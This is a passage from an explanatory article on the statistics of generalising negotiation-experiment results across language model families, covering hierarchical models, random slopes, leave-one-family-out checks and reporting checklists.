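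In Liang and Xu's data, the buyer's strength corresponds to the actor effect and the seller's softness to the partner effect. The relationship effect is whatever remains after both, such as a model doing unusually badly against one opponent. To separate it from chance, the same pair must negotiate repeatedly, which is much easier to arrange with software than with people. Unlike people, models can also negotiate with copies of themselves, which allows a check like the one above.

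### Can a handful of families be a sample?

The social relations model usually treats people as a sample from a large population. Language model families are harder to see this way. An analysis can treat them as *random*, meaning as examples of a larger group, or as *fixed*, meaning that the claim covers only the families tested. The choice greatly affects the precision of the result. With *S* = 30, three families with 1,000 pairs each give the average effect in those three families to within about 1 point. If *T* is 10, the same data give the average effect in families generally to within about 25 points.

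One objection to the wide interval is that researchers don't choose families at random. They choose ones that are popular, affordable and easy to reach, and they have few to choose from. If a claim covers only ten developers that exist today, testing six leaves four unknown, and the standard error falls from 4.1 points to 2.6. Testing all ten would eliminate the uncertainty from *T*.

The second calculation is right for a firm choosing among current products. But most general claims are also meant to cover next year's models, and no study can test all of those. The random model can be used even if the tested families were not chosen at random. It assumes that an untested family may differ from the tested ones about as much as they differ from each other. Without some assumption of this kind, we could not infer anything about a fourth family from results on three.

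Because the families were not selected at random, the interval is more likely to be too narrow than too wide. The tested families may resemble each other through distillation or shared data in ways that future families will not. If this gives their effects a correlation of 0.3, six families provide only as much information as 2.4 independent ones.

A similar dispute arose over Clark's argument about words. Schuurman (2011) summarises the objection that researchers often match or counterbalance their words instead of drawing them at random, which greatly reduces the bias in the standard test. The equivalent here is to run every method on every family, so that a family with a high deal rate raises both sides of the comparison equally. This removes the family term from the estimated method effect, but the family-by-method term remains, so this design doesn't make up for testing too few families.

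Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, argues that when a study tests very few models, its results should be treated as descriptions of those models. Any generalisation should concern the test items, which researchers can sample from a defined population. This approach suits a study of three model families negotiating over hundreds of products. Such a study can establish that a persona helps these models sell second-hand goods in general.

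A less pessimistic response is to combine studies. *We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis* (2022), a reply to Yarkoni, recommends incremental steps and meta-analysis. Earlier studies can supply the estimate of *T* that a small new study lacks. If researchers knew that *T* was 10, the interval from three families would shrink from ±25 points to ±11. The two estimates of 9 used above come from different games and methods, so they are only a rough guide to *T*, but each new study that reports results by family would improve the estimate.

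### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates all the families' effects together and assumes that they come from a common distribution with spread *T*. It pulls each family's estimate towards the average, and pulls harder when the family has little data:

estimate = *w* × family's own effect + (1 − *w*) × average effect

*w* = *T*² / (*T*² + *S*²/*n*)

Suppose a family's measured effect is +20 and the average is +8, with *T* = 10 and *S* = 30 again. With 50 pairs, *w* is 0.85 and the estimate is +18. With nine pairs, *w* is 0.5 and the estimate is +14. The estimate is closer to the average when the sample is small, which helps protect researchers from taking a lucky result too seriously.

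*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) explains that models of this kind became the usual remedy for Clark's fallacy in psychology. Their use is now spreading to AI testing. The UK's AI Security Institute offers HiBayES, a framework for data with several levels, such as repeated attempts at questions within subject areas. In a report from the US standards agency NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use such models to estimate how hard each test item is and where the variation in scores comes from.

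A hierarchical statistical model can still omit the family-by-method term. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six language models and repeated its main analysis with a *random intercept* for each, which treats the six as a sample from a wider population. Differences between them accounted for 36% of the variation in one of the errors studied. A random intercept lets models differ in how often they make the error, but it assumes that a change in the experiment has the same effect on the odds in every model, so it does not allow for *T*. Allowing for *T* requires a *random slope*, which is a separate method effect for each model or family.

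Random slopes are often difficult to estimate. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation, tried two statistical models in which effects could vary by language model. Both produced *singular fits*, meaning the software estimated some part of the variation as exactly zero or two parts as perfectly correlated. The study reported a simpler statistical model with only a random intercept for each language model, and published details of the failed fits. A singular fit usually means the data are too sparse to estimate the variation, so it is poor evidence that all language models respond alike.

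Lin suggests at least 20 models for stable estimates of this kind of variation, more than most negotiation studies include. With fewer models, a Bayesian analysis can add a prior assumption about *T*, but the result will depend heavily on that assumption, so the researcher should show it under both a small and a large assumed *T*. It is simpler to calculate one average effect per family and apply an ordinary *t*-interval. If every family has the same amount of data, this estimates the average effect almost as well.

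### Leaving one family out

The most direct way to test whether a finding transfers is to predict the result for a model family left out of the analysis. Researchers set aside all of one developer's models, estimate the effect from the others and compare that estimate with the effect in the models they set aside. They repeat this for each developer. They have to leave out the whole family, because including even one of its models would make the prediction too easy.

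The table shows this for the happy persona in Luca and colleagues' study and for removing messages in Liang and Xu's. Each prediction is the average of the other developers' effects. The last column shows the error from assuming that the change has no effect. All figures are in percentage points.

| Change | Developer left out | Predicted | Actual | Error | Error if "no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
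| Happy persona (deal rate) | OpenAI | +15 | +11 | 4 | 11 |
| | Google | +17 | +5 | 12 | 5 |
| | Anthropic | +14 | +14 | 1 | 14 |
| | DeepSeek | +10 | +27 | 17 | 27 |
| No messages (buyer's share) | OpenAI | −4 | +12 | 16 | 12 |
| | Google | +4 | −4 | 8 | 4 |
| | Alibaba | +4 | −3 | 7 | 3 |

Predicting each developer's result from the other developers' results gives the right direction every time for the happy persona, and is more accurate than assuming no effect in three cases out of four. For the removal of messages, the same method gives the wrong direction for all three developers, so assuming no effect would have been more accurate each time.

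These errors also mean that the average effect is known more precisely than the effect in the next family. With six families, *T* = 10 and 500 pairs each, the average is known to within about 11 points, but the 95% prediction interval for a seventh family is about ±28 points. If the average effect is +15, the method probably helps in most families, but it could still do harm in the one a firm is about to buy.

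Leaving one family out doesn't test whether a finding will survive changes that affect all developers at once, such as a new way of training models to reason. Researchers can test this by leaving out the newest generation instead and predicting its behaviour from that of older models.

### What to report

Lin's workflow lists minimum details for any study of language models, including exact versions and dates, settings, prompts, raw outputs, code and the number of independent units. A study that compares families should report the following:

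- *The claim.* State whether it covers only the models tested, current models from these developers, or language models in general. The title and abstract should match.
- *The counts at every level.* Give the number of families, models per family, items and negotiations per item. A total of 100,000 negotiations reveals little without them.
- *Results for each model.* Show every model's outcome with and without the method, with standard errors, even if the paper is mainly about the average. Other researchers need these figures to estimate *T*.
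- *A test of the interaction.* Test the difference between the families' effects directly, and give the result in both percentage points and odds if the families start from different levels.
- *The spread between families.* Give an estimate of *T* with its interval, or state that the study has too few families for one.
- *The statistical model.* Say whether families are fixed or random and whether each has its own method effect. Mention any versions that failed to fit.
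- *Buyer and seller results.* Report them separately, and adjust for the opponents each model met.
- *The influence of single models.* Repeat the main analysis without the most unusual model, as with Qwen3-Max above.
- *Predictions for omitted families.* With three or more families, leave each one out in turn and compare the errors with those from assuming no effect.
- *What was planned.* List the comparisons chosen in advance and all the others tried. Lin recommends a small main set with a correction for multiple tests, and labelling the rest as exploratory.
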